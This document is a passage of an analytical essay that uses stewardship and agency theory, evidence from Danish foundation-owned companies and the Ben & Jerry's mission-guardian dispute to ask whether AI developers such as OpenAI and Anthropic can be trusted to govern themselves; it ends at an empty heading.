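# When AI developers claim to be stewards: what the governance evidence says

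## What does stewardship theory say, and when should it hold?

Stewardship theory is a management theory about managers who serve their organisation well without close supervision. Its proponents hold that some managers put the organisation's long-term aims ahead of personal gain, that certain psychological and organisational conditions make this more likely, and that heavy control can do harm under those conditions. They developed the theory around 1990 in response to agency theory, which is older and still dominant. Agency theorists assume that managers' interests diverge from those of the people they work for, so managers need monitoring and the right incentives.

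The dispute matters in practice because outsiders need to know when they can trust a company to restrain itself. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made this question more important. Several of them say they act for humanity as a whole, and they offer their legal structures and published safety commitments as reasons to believe it. Nobody wrote either theory with such companies in mind, but stewardship theory is still useful here because its proponents named the conditions under which trust should work, and outsiders can look for those conditions.

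### The principal-agent problem

An owner who hires a manager hands over some decisions and can no longer see how the manager makes them. The owner is the principal, the person or group on whose behalf the manager is supposed to act. In *Agency Theory* (1989), a review of the field, Eisenhardt attributed the difficulty to the two having different goals while dividing the work between them. A shop owner who lives abroad, for example, can read the accounts but cannot tell whether weak sales came from a bad season or from a manager who closes early.

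Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, turned this old worry into a theory of costs. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. If both parties pursue their own utility, they argued, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. The resulting agency costs have three parts:

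agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to limit the agent's freedom, through budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it won't take certain harmful actions, or that it will compensate the principal if it does. The residual loss is the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best. Jensen and Meckling measured that gap after both sides had chosen their best level of monitoring and bonding, so even a well-designed arrangement leaves some loss.

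On this account, a developer's safety commitment or unusual legal structure is a form of bonding, in which the company limits its own freedom to act in order to win trust. Whether the bond is worth anything depends on what the company would lose by breaking it.

Jensen and Meckling found the agency problem in nonprofit settings too, including universities, cooperatives, unions and government bodies, and at every level of management. A charity that appoints the directors of an AI company has still delegated decisions to people it cannot fully observe. Jensen and Meckling also warned against treating a firm as a person with motives. They described it as a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals whose aims conflict. This warning applies to the claim that a company is a steward. Only the people who run the company can have a steward's motives, and its rules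 determine whose motives prevail when they disagree.

Agency theorists' two main remedies are monitoring the agent's behaviour and tying rewards to measurable results, according to TheoryHub's *Agency Theory*, a university review of the field. They usually recommend the second when the agent knows far more than the principal and monitoring is impossible. A listed company can use its share price as a rough measure of results, but a company that says it serves humanity has no comparable figure on which to base pay.

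### The reply from stewardship theory

Jensen and Meckling opened their paper with a passage in which Adam Smith compared company directors to "the stewards of a rich man", who excuse themselves from attending to small matters. This introduced the steward into the modern debate as an example of negligence. Lex Donaldson and James Davis used the term in the opposite sense in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (1991). They disagreed with the standard advice that someone other than the chief executive should chair the board. They argued that if the executive wants to do the job well, the board should ask whether its structure helps, and that having one person in both roles gives the company a clear line of command.

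That early version left open which managers deserve such freedom. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997), in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*, answered this by making the theory conditional. They described a steward as someone for whom "pro-organizational, collectivistic behaviors have higher utility than individualistic, self-serving behaviors". Stewards still pursue what they value most, but they get more satisfaction from the organisation's success than from what they could take out of it, and therefore value cooperation above defection.

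### The conditions, one by one

The 1997 paper sorts its conditions into facts about the manager's psychology and facts about the situation in which the manager works.

The first psychological condition is intrinsic motivation. A steward works for growth, achievement and the satisfaction of the task, while an agent works for pay, perks and security. For example, a hospital pharmacist is intrinsically motivated if she rechecks doses at the end of a shift because errors trouble her, even though nobody audits that hour. A bonus would make her little more careful, and some researchers think it could make her less careful, an effect they call crowding out.

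Identification means that managers adopt the organisation's aims as their own and feel its successes and failures personally. A head teacher who identifies with the school might lie awake over a poor inspection. But identification may also make people less willing to speak up. Hernandez (2007), in *Stewardship*, a doctoral dissertation based on a workplace survey and a controlled experiment, found that leaders who fostered belonging and identification directly reduced their followers' moral courage. She had predicted the reverse. She suggests that a kind of moral loafing may explain the result, in which people who feel part of a good organisation see less need to raise awkward objections themselves. Companies whose staff share a strong sense of mission have reason to take this finding seriously.

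The last psychological condition is that stewards rely more on personal power, which rests on expertise and other people's respect, than on the positional power to give orders, reward and punish. An engineer has personal power if colleagues bring her their designs even though she is nobody's boss. This power grows slowly within relationships and survives a change of job title. It also has a disadvantage for the principal, because a manager is hard to dismiss if the staff would leave with her.

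Of the situational conditions, management style matters most directly. Davis and colleagues contrasted control-oriented management, in which some people make decisions and others carry them out, with involvement-oriented management, in which workers share in decisions and superiors trust them. The two styles differ most when risk rises, because control-oriented managers add checks while involvement-oriented managers give workers more training and authority. In a car factory, for example, involvement-oriented managers would let any worker stop the line, rather than require the worker to find a supervisor first as control-oriented managers would.

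Involvement is associated with a long time horizon because the benefits of trust take years to appear. A vineyard owner who replaces ageing vines accepts several years without a crop from those rows. A hired manager whose contract depends on this year's profit will leave the old vines in the ground, even if he cares deeply about the wine.

Collectivism is the first of two cultural conditions. In a collectivist setting, people see themselves as members of a group and put its goals ahead of their own, as when salespeople pass leads to whichever colleague can best close the deal. Superiors' attitudes also matter, because stewardship they do not value may not last. In an experiment with 222 participants, part of research that the Journal of Management Studies summarised for general readers, supervisors with a collectivist outlook were significantly more likely to admire an employee's stewardship.

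The other cultural condition is low power distance, meaning that people do not accept large inequalities of power as natural. In an operating theatre with low power distance, a junior nurse can tell the surgeon to stop and count the swabs. This condition is hard to combine with the first, collectivism. Collectivist countries tended to have high power distance in the psychologist Geert Hofstede's surveys of national cultures, on which this part of the theory rests. Under the propositions in the 1997 paper, each condition makes stewardship more likely, but there is no rule for weighing one against another, so assessing a company that meets four conditions and fails three is a matter of judgement.

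### When principal and manager choose differently

In the 1997 model, the relationship depends on the principal's choice as well as the manager's disposition. The principal can set up an agency relationship with controls or a stewardship relationship based on trust. Neither side can be certain what the other will do.

| | Manager acts as an agent | Manager acts as a steward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Principal chooses an agency relationship** | Each side expects self-interest from the other. Controls keep the potential losses down. | The manager works under controls that he or she does not need, and feels frustrated and betrayed. |
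| **Principal chooses a stewardship relationship** | The manager takes advantage of the freedom. The principal is angry and feels betrayed. | Both sides work for the same ends, and potential performance is at its highest. |

Davis and colleagues likened this choice to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mutual agency corresponds to mutual defection and is safe but mediocre. The comparison holds only in part, because a real steward prefers to cooperate with a principal who cooperates. Depending on what they expect of each other, two stewards can therefore settle into lasting trust or into mutual suspicion. Suspicion can develop if a principal who expects the worst imposes controls and the frustrated manager gradually stops going beyond the contract.

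The lower left cell matters most for judging AI developers. Here the principal has given up monitoring because of a false belief about the manager's character. The manager has both the motive and the opportunity to exploit the principal, who has fewer ways of finding out than an ordinary suspicious owner would.

Davis and colleagues described these outcomes in words, but simple arithmetic brings out what the table implies. Let *p* be the probability that the manager is a steward. Let *G* be what the principal gains by trusting a steward instead of controlling one, and let *L* be what the principal loses by trusting a self-interested manager instead of controlling one. Trust pays, on average, when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when

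*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the principal should trust anyone who is more likely than not to be a steward. If the loss is nine times the gain, the principal needs to be 90% sure, and at ninety-nine times the gain, 99% sure. An investor with shares in fifty companies can accept a low threshold, because one betrayal costs a fiftieth of the portfolio. The leaders of several AI companies have said that their technology could cause a catastrophe. If they are right, the possible loss is very large, and much of it would fall on people who had no part in the decision to trust. The calculation also leaves out timing. A betrayed principal can normally tighten the controls or dismiss the manager, but this only helps if the harm comes slowly enough.

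Krzeminska and Zeyen (2016), in *A Stewardship Cost Perspective on the Governance of Delegation Relationships*, pointed out that motives are usually hidden and easy to disguise, which makes it hard for a principal to know whether a manager is a steward. A principal who plans to monitor the manager can correct part of a poor choice later through pay and supervision, but one who plans to rely on trust has to choose well at the start, because stewards respond poorly to those tools. According to earlier research they cite, the intuitive shortcut of choosing people who resemble oneself does not work.

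Krzeminska and Zeyen's example of selecting partners properly is Dialogue Social Enterprise, a German organisation that employs blind guides to lead visitors through exhibitions in total darkness and licenses the model to partners abroad. Its founder, Andreas Heinecke, tells would-be partners the most unpleasant facts at the first meetings to put off anyone who has come for the money. About two years usually pass between first contact and a signed contract, and over two decades the organisation grew by roughly one site a year. Krzeminska and Zeyen count such slow growth among the costs of stewardship. Few companies racing competitors to market could grow that slowly, and a company that hires and raises money quickly has had little chance to select its people or investors this way.

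Some dangers remain even in the best cell of the table. Krzeminska and Zeyen cite earlier work on groupthink, rigidity, misplaced credit for success and escalating commitment to failing plans. All of these can occur among people who trust one another and sincerely want the same thing.

### Whose welfare does the steward protect?

In the 1997 account, the steward serves the organisation and, through it, the owners. By that standard, an executive who devotes a career to building up a tobacco company, at some personal sacrifice, is a model steward regardless of the harm to smokers.

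Morela Hernandez, a scholar of organisational behaviour, defined stewardship more broadly in *Toward an Understanding of the Psychology of Stewardship* (2012), as the extent to which a person willingly sets aside personal interests to protect the long-term welfare of others. She had already written of responsibility for the long-term wellbeing of both society and the organisation in *Promoting Stewardship Behavior in Organizations* (2008). Her dissertation quotes an older image of the steward as someone who governs on behalf of a king too young to rule. Such a steward must one day hand the power back, an obligation that the management literature mostly leaves aside.

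When AI developers say that they serve humanity, they are claiming stewardship in Hernandez's sense. The 1997 conditions, however, are conditions for loyalty to an organisation. People who are intrinsically motivated, identify with their company, trust one another and plan for the long term may serve that company very well while outsiders bear the risk. A developer could therefore meet all the 1997 conditions and still serve only itself. The two kinds of stewardship coincide only when the company's success also benefits the public, and the hard cases are those in which it does not.

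Dutta and colleagues (2011) examined such trade-offs between social, organisational and managerial goals. They used "social stewardship" to mean conduct that neither agency theory nor ordinary stewardship theory explains, and they judged it best for society. But they also concluded that it was not a viable way to manage a company under the business and regulatory conditions of the time, and they addressed this conclusion to policymakers dealing with publicly traded companies. Developers that have adopted unusual legal structures can answer that they did so to change those conditions, though whether the structures have that effect is an empirical question.

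### The circularity objection

A researcher who calls managers stewards only because their companies did well cannot then use stewardship to explain the good results. No result could count against that explanation, because the researcher would call the managers agents if their companies had done badly. Observers can easily make the same mistake with AI developers. When a company releases a powerful model and nothing terrible happens, they may credit the company's responsible character, even though the model may have been too weak to do much damage.

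Krzeminska and Zeyen found the stewardship literature conceptually ambiguous, with many studies leaving unclear what they meant by stewardship behaviour. Some studies used attention to customers as a proxy for stewardship, while others rejected that measure as a poor fit. *Stewardship Climate Scale* (Neubaum, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) stated that no earlier empirical study had used a validated measure of stewardship. Agency theory has been criticised on similar grounds. Eisenhardt's review reports the sociologist Charles Perrow's complaint that it can hardly be tested empirically.

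Observers can answer this objection by recording the conditions before the results come in. Neubaum and colleagues did this with a questionnaire they developed by surveying 846 managers and subordinates at 221 firms in the United States and Australia. Its items include whether employees feel that they own the organisation in some sense, rather than merely work for it, and whether managers make most decisions without consulting subordinates, according to IEDP's summary for executives, *Stewardship, Performance and Innovation*. Staff can answer both without knowing the year's profits. In *An Empirical Test of Stewardship Theory*, Davis, Frankforter and colleagues (2007) likewise used the 1997 conditions to predict which chief executives would behave as stewards, so the prediction could have failed.

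This reply keeps the theory from being empty, but a particular company is still hard to judge. Most of the psychological conditions are observed through what people say about themselves, and people who want to be trusted know which answers to give. In *The stewardship organization*, Lehrer and Segal (2020) argue that a stated mission is not enough to identify a stewardship organisation. One must also establish whether its members have absorbed the higher purpose so thoroughly that it shapes how the organisation runs from day to day. They propose litmus tests to separate such organisations from those whose social values are secondary or a marketing ploy.

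### Questions to put to AI developers

An outsider can use five questions to check whether the theory fits an AI developer. Some restate the 1997 conditions, and others are needed because a self-interested manager can imitate a steward.

| Question | What an observer can look at | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What motivates the people in charge, and what do they stand to gain? | Pay, shareholdings, and offers they accepted or refused | The theory: intrinsic motivation |
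| How far ahead can they afford to look? | Funding needs, investors' rights, release schedules | The theory: long time horizon |
| Who exactly is the principal? | Charters, legal duties, and who can enforce them | Assumed by the theory, and necessary to test it |
| Can anyone remove the manager? | Voting rights, powers of appointment, and past attempts to use them | Necessary to test it |
| How do they behave when they think nobody is watching? | Internal records, testimony, incidents that came out later | Necessary to test it |

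Pay and shareholdings are better evidence of motive than interviews, but they are not conclusive. Founders with large stakes may still care more about the work than the money, and power or fame can motivate those with no stake. Cases in which a manager gave up something valuable are the most informative.

The 1997 model assumes a definite principal, because the owners of an ordinary company are easy to identify. "Humanity" cannot give instructions, read reports or vote. A manager who claims to serve humanity also decides what serving it means, and may do so sincerely. Without a definite principal, nobody can say whether the manager has been loyal, so the claim of stewardship cannot be refuted.

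The power to remove a manager matters under stewardship theory as well as agency theory. Keay (2017), in *Stewardship theory*, argues that board accountability is as relevant under the first as under the second, even though stewardship theorists start by assuming that directors are loyal and professional. The table of choices supports his argument, because a principal who trusts the wrong manager needs a way to remove that manager, and a real steward loses little by granting it.

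The clearest test is how managers behave when no one is monitoring them. A manager who fits agency theory should behave worse, while a steward should behave the same. Good public conduct and a well-written safety policy are consistent with both theories. The evidence that can distinguish them usually comes late and from outside the company's own disclosures, when a court orders the release of internal messages, a former employee testifies, or an incident exposes a decision that the company had expected to keep private.

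## What have studies of other companies and foundations found?

Researchers can rarely observe managers who believe nobody is watching. Most have instead compared the performance of companies under tighter and looser oversight, nearly always in financial terms.

### Chief executives as chairs, and founders' pay

In an early test of stewardship theory, Donaldson and Davis compared shareholders' returns at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board with returns at companies that separated the roles. They favoured combining the roles, while agency theorists object that a chief executive who chairs the board leads his or her own supervisors. The results failed to support agency theory and gave some support to stewardship theory. The main difficulty with such comparisons is that a board may appoint a chief executive as chair because he or she is already doing well, in which case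 the combined role did not cause the good returns that preceded it.

The early result did not hold up as a general rule. *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) pooled 31 studies and found no consistent link between combining the roles and financial performance. This counts against the idea that one arrangement suits all companies. It is compatible with the conditional theory of 1997, under which a combined role would help stewards but give self-interested managers more freedom, so the two effects might cancel out. But researchers would also find an average near zero if the arrangement made no difference.

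A 2007 study by Davis and colleagues tested the conditions for stewardship more directly. They surveyed chief executives and directors at 100 listed US companies and matched the answers from each company. Three variables from the 1997 model predicted whether the chief executive behaved as a steward. Asking directors as well as executives reduces the reliance on managers' descriptions of themselves, though directors may think well of someone they chose. A survey also cannot establish whether the conditions caused the stewardship or resulted from it.

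Pay is a more concrete sign of motive. *Stewards, Agents, and the Founder Discount* (Wasserman, 2006) found that founders of private American ventures accepted lower pay than executives who joined later. This fits the idea of a steward who cares about more than money, but a founder with a large shareholding may expect to gain far more from the company's growth than from a salary. Even founders who make a real sacrifice may do so only for the company's benefit.

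### Companies that belong to foundations

Companies controlled by foundations are a closer precedent for a charity in charge of an AI developer. Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company A.P. Møller-Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*. A founder typically gives a controlling stake to a foundation, a nonprofit without owners, which then holds the company indefinitely. Under Danish law the founder cannot take the gift back.

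Simple agency theory predicts that these companies will perform badly. Most foundation boards choose their own successors, and neither shareholders nor a hostile bidder can remove them. Directors get a fixed fee, averaging a little over $13,000 a year, with no bonus or share options. A state regulator checks that they obey the law and the foundation's charter, but it cannot intervene in business decisions and can replace directors only for gross violations.

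Earlier studies nevertheless found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others, with steadier earnings. Hansmann and Thomsen caution that foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the figures. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their successful companies stay in the figures. They also note that smaller foundation-owned companies tended to do worse than comparable companies, while larger ones tended to do better.

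### How Hansmann and Thomsen measured managerial distance

Because ordinary companies were an uncertain basis for comparison, Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with one another. An earlier version of their work, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), introduced "managerial distance", a measure of how separate a foundation's board is from the management of the company it owns. Distance is lowest when the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no staff or office of its own. It is highest when the boards share no members, the foundation has its own premises, and outside investors hold some of the company's shares. The researchers expected directors at a distance to act as "virtual owners", viewing the company much as a profit-seeking outside owner would.

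The 2018 version uses a different name for the measure, the Foundation Governance Index, and awards one point for each of six features.

| Feature | What earns the point | Why it might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board separation | No more than two people sit on both boards | Directors do not have to judge their own work |
| Private outside owners | Others hold some of the shares, which do not trade publicly | Minority owners may complain about poor results |
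| Listed shares | Some shares trade on the stock exchange | The share price gives directors an outside assessment |
| Several companies | The foundation controls more than one company | Directors can compare them, and could sell one |
| Separate premises | The foundation and company have different addresses | Directors keep a more detached view |
| General charitable purpose | The charter commits the foundation to charity in general | Directors want profits so that they can give more away |

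The second and third features exclude each other, so the highest possible score is five.

Hansmann and Thomsen applied the index to 110 non-financial companies between 2003 and 2008, in each of which the foundation held more than half the votes. Their main measure of performance was return on assets (profit before interest and tax as a percentage of total assets), which averaged 5%. After they allowed for size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the index was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference relative to that average.

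Board separation is the simplest example of this pattern. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned returns of 6.4%, and the rest earned 3.8%. Returns were highest where the boards overlapped slightly rather than being fully separate, with company directors filling no more than a quarter of the foundation's seats, which means one or two people on a typical board of six. A foundation's board apparently benefits from having someone who knows the company well, as long as such people do not dominate it.

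Causation could run the other way, since a profitable company can more easily attract investors and pay for a separate office. To check, the researchers calculated the 1998 index for 84 of the companies. The 1998 scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, but 1998 profits did not predict high scores later. This is useful evidence, although the researchers acknowledge that a single year's profit is erratic.

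A more serious weakness is that the scores barely changed during the study. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, a method called company fixed effects, the association shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They set this result aside because the whole model explained no significant share of profitability, and because governance varied almost entirely between companies rather than over time. That is a fair defence, but it means the main result depends on comparing companies that may differ in ways nobody measured. They also could not establish which of the six features mattered. When they included the features separately in one model, only outside ownership came close to significance.

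One plausible mechanism is the replacement of chief executives. In a typical year about 6.5% of the companies changed their chief executive, a low rate by international standards. Each extra point on the index was associated with 1.6 times the odds of replacement, and the link seemed stronger where profits were poor. The people at the top of these structures are largely unsupervised, but results were better where they were more willing to replace the managers below them. The Danish evidence therefore suggests that unpaid or modestly paid overseers can do the monitoring that agency theorists recommend, even without a financial incentive. It gives little support to the idea that managers do best when left alone.

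### Why self-appointing boards did not ruin these companies

Hansmann and Thomsen considered several ordinary explanations and found them unconvincing. Tax relief helps explain why founders set up foundations, but not the profits decades later. Monopoly is unlikely, because the companies work in many industries and sell more abroad than other Danish firms. The companies also carry little debt, so lenders probably aren't disciplining them. Foundation directors are 64 on average, so few of them are likely to be working towards a better job. They must also disclose conflicts of interest in audited accounts, which makes it harder for them to enrich themselves through side deals.

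This leaves motives other than money. A director with fixed pay has no reason to push up one measurable result at the expense of everything else. Directors also often describe their role as the one the founder set out in the charter, and Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that these directors come to see themselves as the founder's heirs. This resembles identification, one of the conditions in the 1997 theory. Hansmann and Thomsen consider it the more promising explanation for the companies' general success, but their data cannot distinguish it from the simpler possibility that distant boards monitor better.

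The Hempel Foundation's charter, described as typical, says the foundation's first purpose is to continue and develop the Hempel companies on a sound economic basis. Charity comes second and depends on the companies' profits. The charter's content matters because directors of such a foundation have nobody above them, but they have a definite aim and can see from the accounts whether they are achieving it.

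Foundation control worked much less well in Danish banking, which the main sample leaves out mainly for accounting reasons. A 1988 law allowed cooperative savings banks to become listed companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only 6 survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and observers partly blamed weak monitoring by the foundations' directors. The law had required more than half of each foundation's directors to also sit on the bank's board, an overlap that OpenAI's foundation and company also have. Parliament removed the requirement in 2011.

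Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that these banks suffered from having no admired founder whose work the directors wanted to continue. The compulsory overlap seems at least as good an explanation, and both could have contributed. There were only 17 banks and the crisis was worldwide, so the evidence cannot show how much either mattered.

### Evidence from other countries

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) makes a wider comparison, using data from 2001 to 2020 on 296 listed companies from more than 40 countries. Only 97 belonged to foundations, and the study matched these with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies had returns on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than the others, and investors valued them more highly relative to their assets.

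Founders with failing businesses rarely leave them to a foundation, so some of the advantage may come from selection. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that few founders can foresee profits that far ahead. They conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive, not that it is inherently superior. The Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which have an interest in that conclusion, helped fund the research.

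Schröder and Thomsen also found that, among foundation-owned companies, those with listed shares earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than private ones and invested less. Hansmann and Thomsen had expected a stock-market listing to help by giving directors an objective assessment. Schröder and Thomsen suggest instead that outside shareholders weaken the long-term approach that foundations make possible. In separate work on corporate time horizons, Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Their long survival fits the stewardship account, although replacing managers less often could reflect either patience or complacency.

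Nearly all of this research measures financial results, and Block (2020) notes that studies of foundation-owned companies have mostly concentrated on accounting performance. By that standard, a profitable brewery is well governed even if its beer harms people's health. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* uses a broader measure and reports that foundation-owned companies across 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher for environmental, social and governance performance. Such scores combine many aspects of a company's conduct, so the public can't tell from a good score whether the company would hold back a profitable but dangerous product.

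The most relevant financial result is Schröder and Thomsen's finding that the advantage of foundation ownership was greater in the life sciences, where quality is hard to assess. This fits the economic theory of nonprofits, which holds that customers who cannot judge a product may prefer a seller whose managers cannot keep the profits, because those managers have less reason to cheat. Most users cannot assess the safety of AI systems either, so the finding is mildly encouraging. But again the researchers measured the companies' profits and market value, not what happened to patients.

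### Ben & Jerry's

The Danish foundations mostly wanted their companies to make money, but the self-appointing directors at Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker, had a purpose that could cost the owner money. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) treats the company as a warning for investors in AI. Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes in the paper.

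The consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 under an agreement that divided power over the company. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while an eleven-member board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever filled two of the board's seats. The other nine directors were mission guardians, people with power to put a company's social purpose ahead of its investors. They elected one another, chose their own successors, and could be removed only at the request of a majority of the nine.

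For about two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors say that in 2008 they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The conflict became public in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract after 2022. The directors had pressed for this against Unilever's wishes. The chief executive Unilever had chosen for Ben & Jerry's added a promise that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly disowned that statement.

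At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in both countries. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands. The new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two of her colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge both changes.

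### Guardians who do too little or too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little. A board with no financial power of its own may give way to investors, whose money the company needs, and to staff, who often own shares. Fried and Reiter accept this danger but argue that guardians may also act rashly. Nobody can measure how much good guardians do for society, so their pay cannot depend on it, and if investors cannot dismiss them either, little restrains them. They may then harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". By their account, this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever's shareholders lost money while Zinger exchanged an expiring licence for permanent rights. They see the same pattern in the 2023 attempt by OpenAI's directors to dismiss its chief executive.

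Self-appointing boards have worked for generations in Denmark. Fried and Reiter argue that this doesn't refute them, because those boards have little reason to clash with investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends to pay for medical research, and the trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey needs them to support a school. Other companies with a social mission, such as Patagonia, have no profit-seeking investors to override. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine such investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission may sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can end the company's trust.

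Three companies are enough to show that a danger exists, but not how common it is. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove, and Fried and Reiter count both as failures. If half of all such arrangements failed, two independent cases would both fail a quarter of the time. If only a quarter failed, both would still fail about 6% of the time. The cases are also not a random sample, because Fried and Reiter built their concept around a company that had already broken down. They acknowledge the small numbers and do not claim that guardians always fail.

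The harm to Unilever is also hard to separate from its other troubles. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results then, and press coverage linked the fall to rising commodity prices. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after Unilever failed to buy a GSK business and an activist investor joined its board. The divestments and lawsuits are better evidence that the directors' decision harmed the company.

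It is less clear that the mission failed because the guardians had too much power. They could insist on a withdrawal, but Unilever could reverse it because they did not control the chief executive or the company's assets. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Directors with full control of the company might have succeeded, with greater harm to Unilever. If so, the mission failed because power was divided, even though the guardians' independence was what harmed investors.

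Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors went beyond their mission. The company's founding documents described that mission as nonpartisan, and the agreed priorities included sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. The directors disagreed, saying their responsibility for the social mission covered the decision. If guardians answer to nobody, they can settle such a dispute in their own favour. An AI developer's duty to benefit humanity gives guardians much more room to do this than Ben & Jerry's list of eleven priorities.

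### What should carry over to AI developers

The Danish companies show that a charity can run a large business competently. Self-appointing directors with no share in the profits have done so for decades, and nothing about AI makes that impossible. The case for keeping a foundation's board mostly separate from the company's board should also apply to AI companies, because directors in any industry find it hard to judge their own work. The lesson from Ben & Jerry's should apply too, that the good conduct of the first directors is a poor guide to how their successors will behave. The nine independent directors of 2000 had sat on the company's board before the sale, and few people would have expected their successors to fight Unilever two decades later.

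The founder's influence may work differently at AI companies. Danish directors often look back to a founder who died long ago and left a successful company, but founders still run several of the leading AI developers. A director there who identifies with the founder's vision may simply be deferring to the manager the board has to supervise.

AI developers' growth and need for capital weaken the comparison further. The foundation-owned companies in Schröder and Thomsen's sample were 68 years old on average. The average company in the Danish study had assets of a little more than $500 million and financed about half of them with its own equity. Anthropic raised nearly sixty times the value of those assets, $30 billion, in a single funding round in February 2026. A developer that needs new money on that scale has to keep persuading investors, whereas a foundation that lives on its company's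 dividends can risk disappointing them. The weaker results of listed foundation-owned companies suggest that outside investors affect a company even when a foundation controls it.

The biggest difference between these companies and AI developers is the stakes. A poorly governed Danish manufacturer loses a few percentage points of return, and its directors have years to notice and correct the problem. We can't infer from average profits how directors would handle a rare decision that could harm millions of people. The savings banks are the closest Danish parallel, because a bank's failure can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Several savings banks took too much risk even though foundations controlled them. Guardians at an AI developer might have to decide within weeks whether to halt a lucrative release, relying on information from the managers who want to go ahead. None of the statistical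 studies observed directors in that position.

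## Whom do AI developers claim to serve, and who can enforce it?

The purpose in a typical Danish foundation's charter begins with keeping a particular company in good health. AI developers have given themselves much larger purposes. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which was still on its website in August 2026, commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also wrote in the charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty that someone can ask a court to enforce, which raises the question of who could go to court on humanity's behalf.

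### The promises

An unusually specific clause of the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that kept this promise would sacrifice its commercial prospects for outsiders, which is stewardship in Hernandez's broad sense. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival qualified, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

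OpenAI has described its mission differently elsewhere. According to Claims Journal (2026), it used to say it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The tax form it released in November 2025 omitted both "safely" and the words about financial return. Gioino (2026) reported the loss of "safely" in Fortune as the removal of all safety language from the mission. That change is smaller than it sounds, because the shorter wording matches the mission in the 2018 charter, which deals with safety in a separate section. Dropping the words about financial return may matter more, since they ruled out a motive that OpenAI's investors have.

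*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission but leaves out the sentence about fiduciary duty. In it, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promises to be open about when and why the company changes its principles, and writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". In 2023, he similarly said that the board's power to fire him mattered. A steward would be expected to make such statements, but they require little sacrifice until someone tries to use that power.

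Anthropic states its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. The programmer Willison (2026) compared copies from different years. In 2021 Anthropic promised to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, keeps the later wording. Neither version includes a way to measure success.

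The word "steward" appears in neither OpenAI's charter nor Altman's principles. The legal scholar Gad Weiss uses it in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), where "Alignment Stewards" are people, such as Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial interest in a company and receive control rights so that they can protect the public. Management theorists use "steward" for the manager, whom Weiss's stewards would supervise.

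### Loyalty to the company and loyalty to the public

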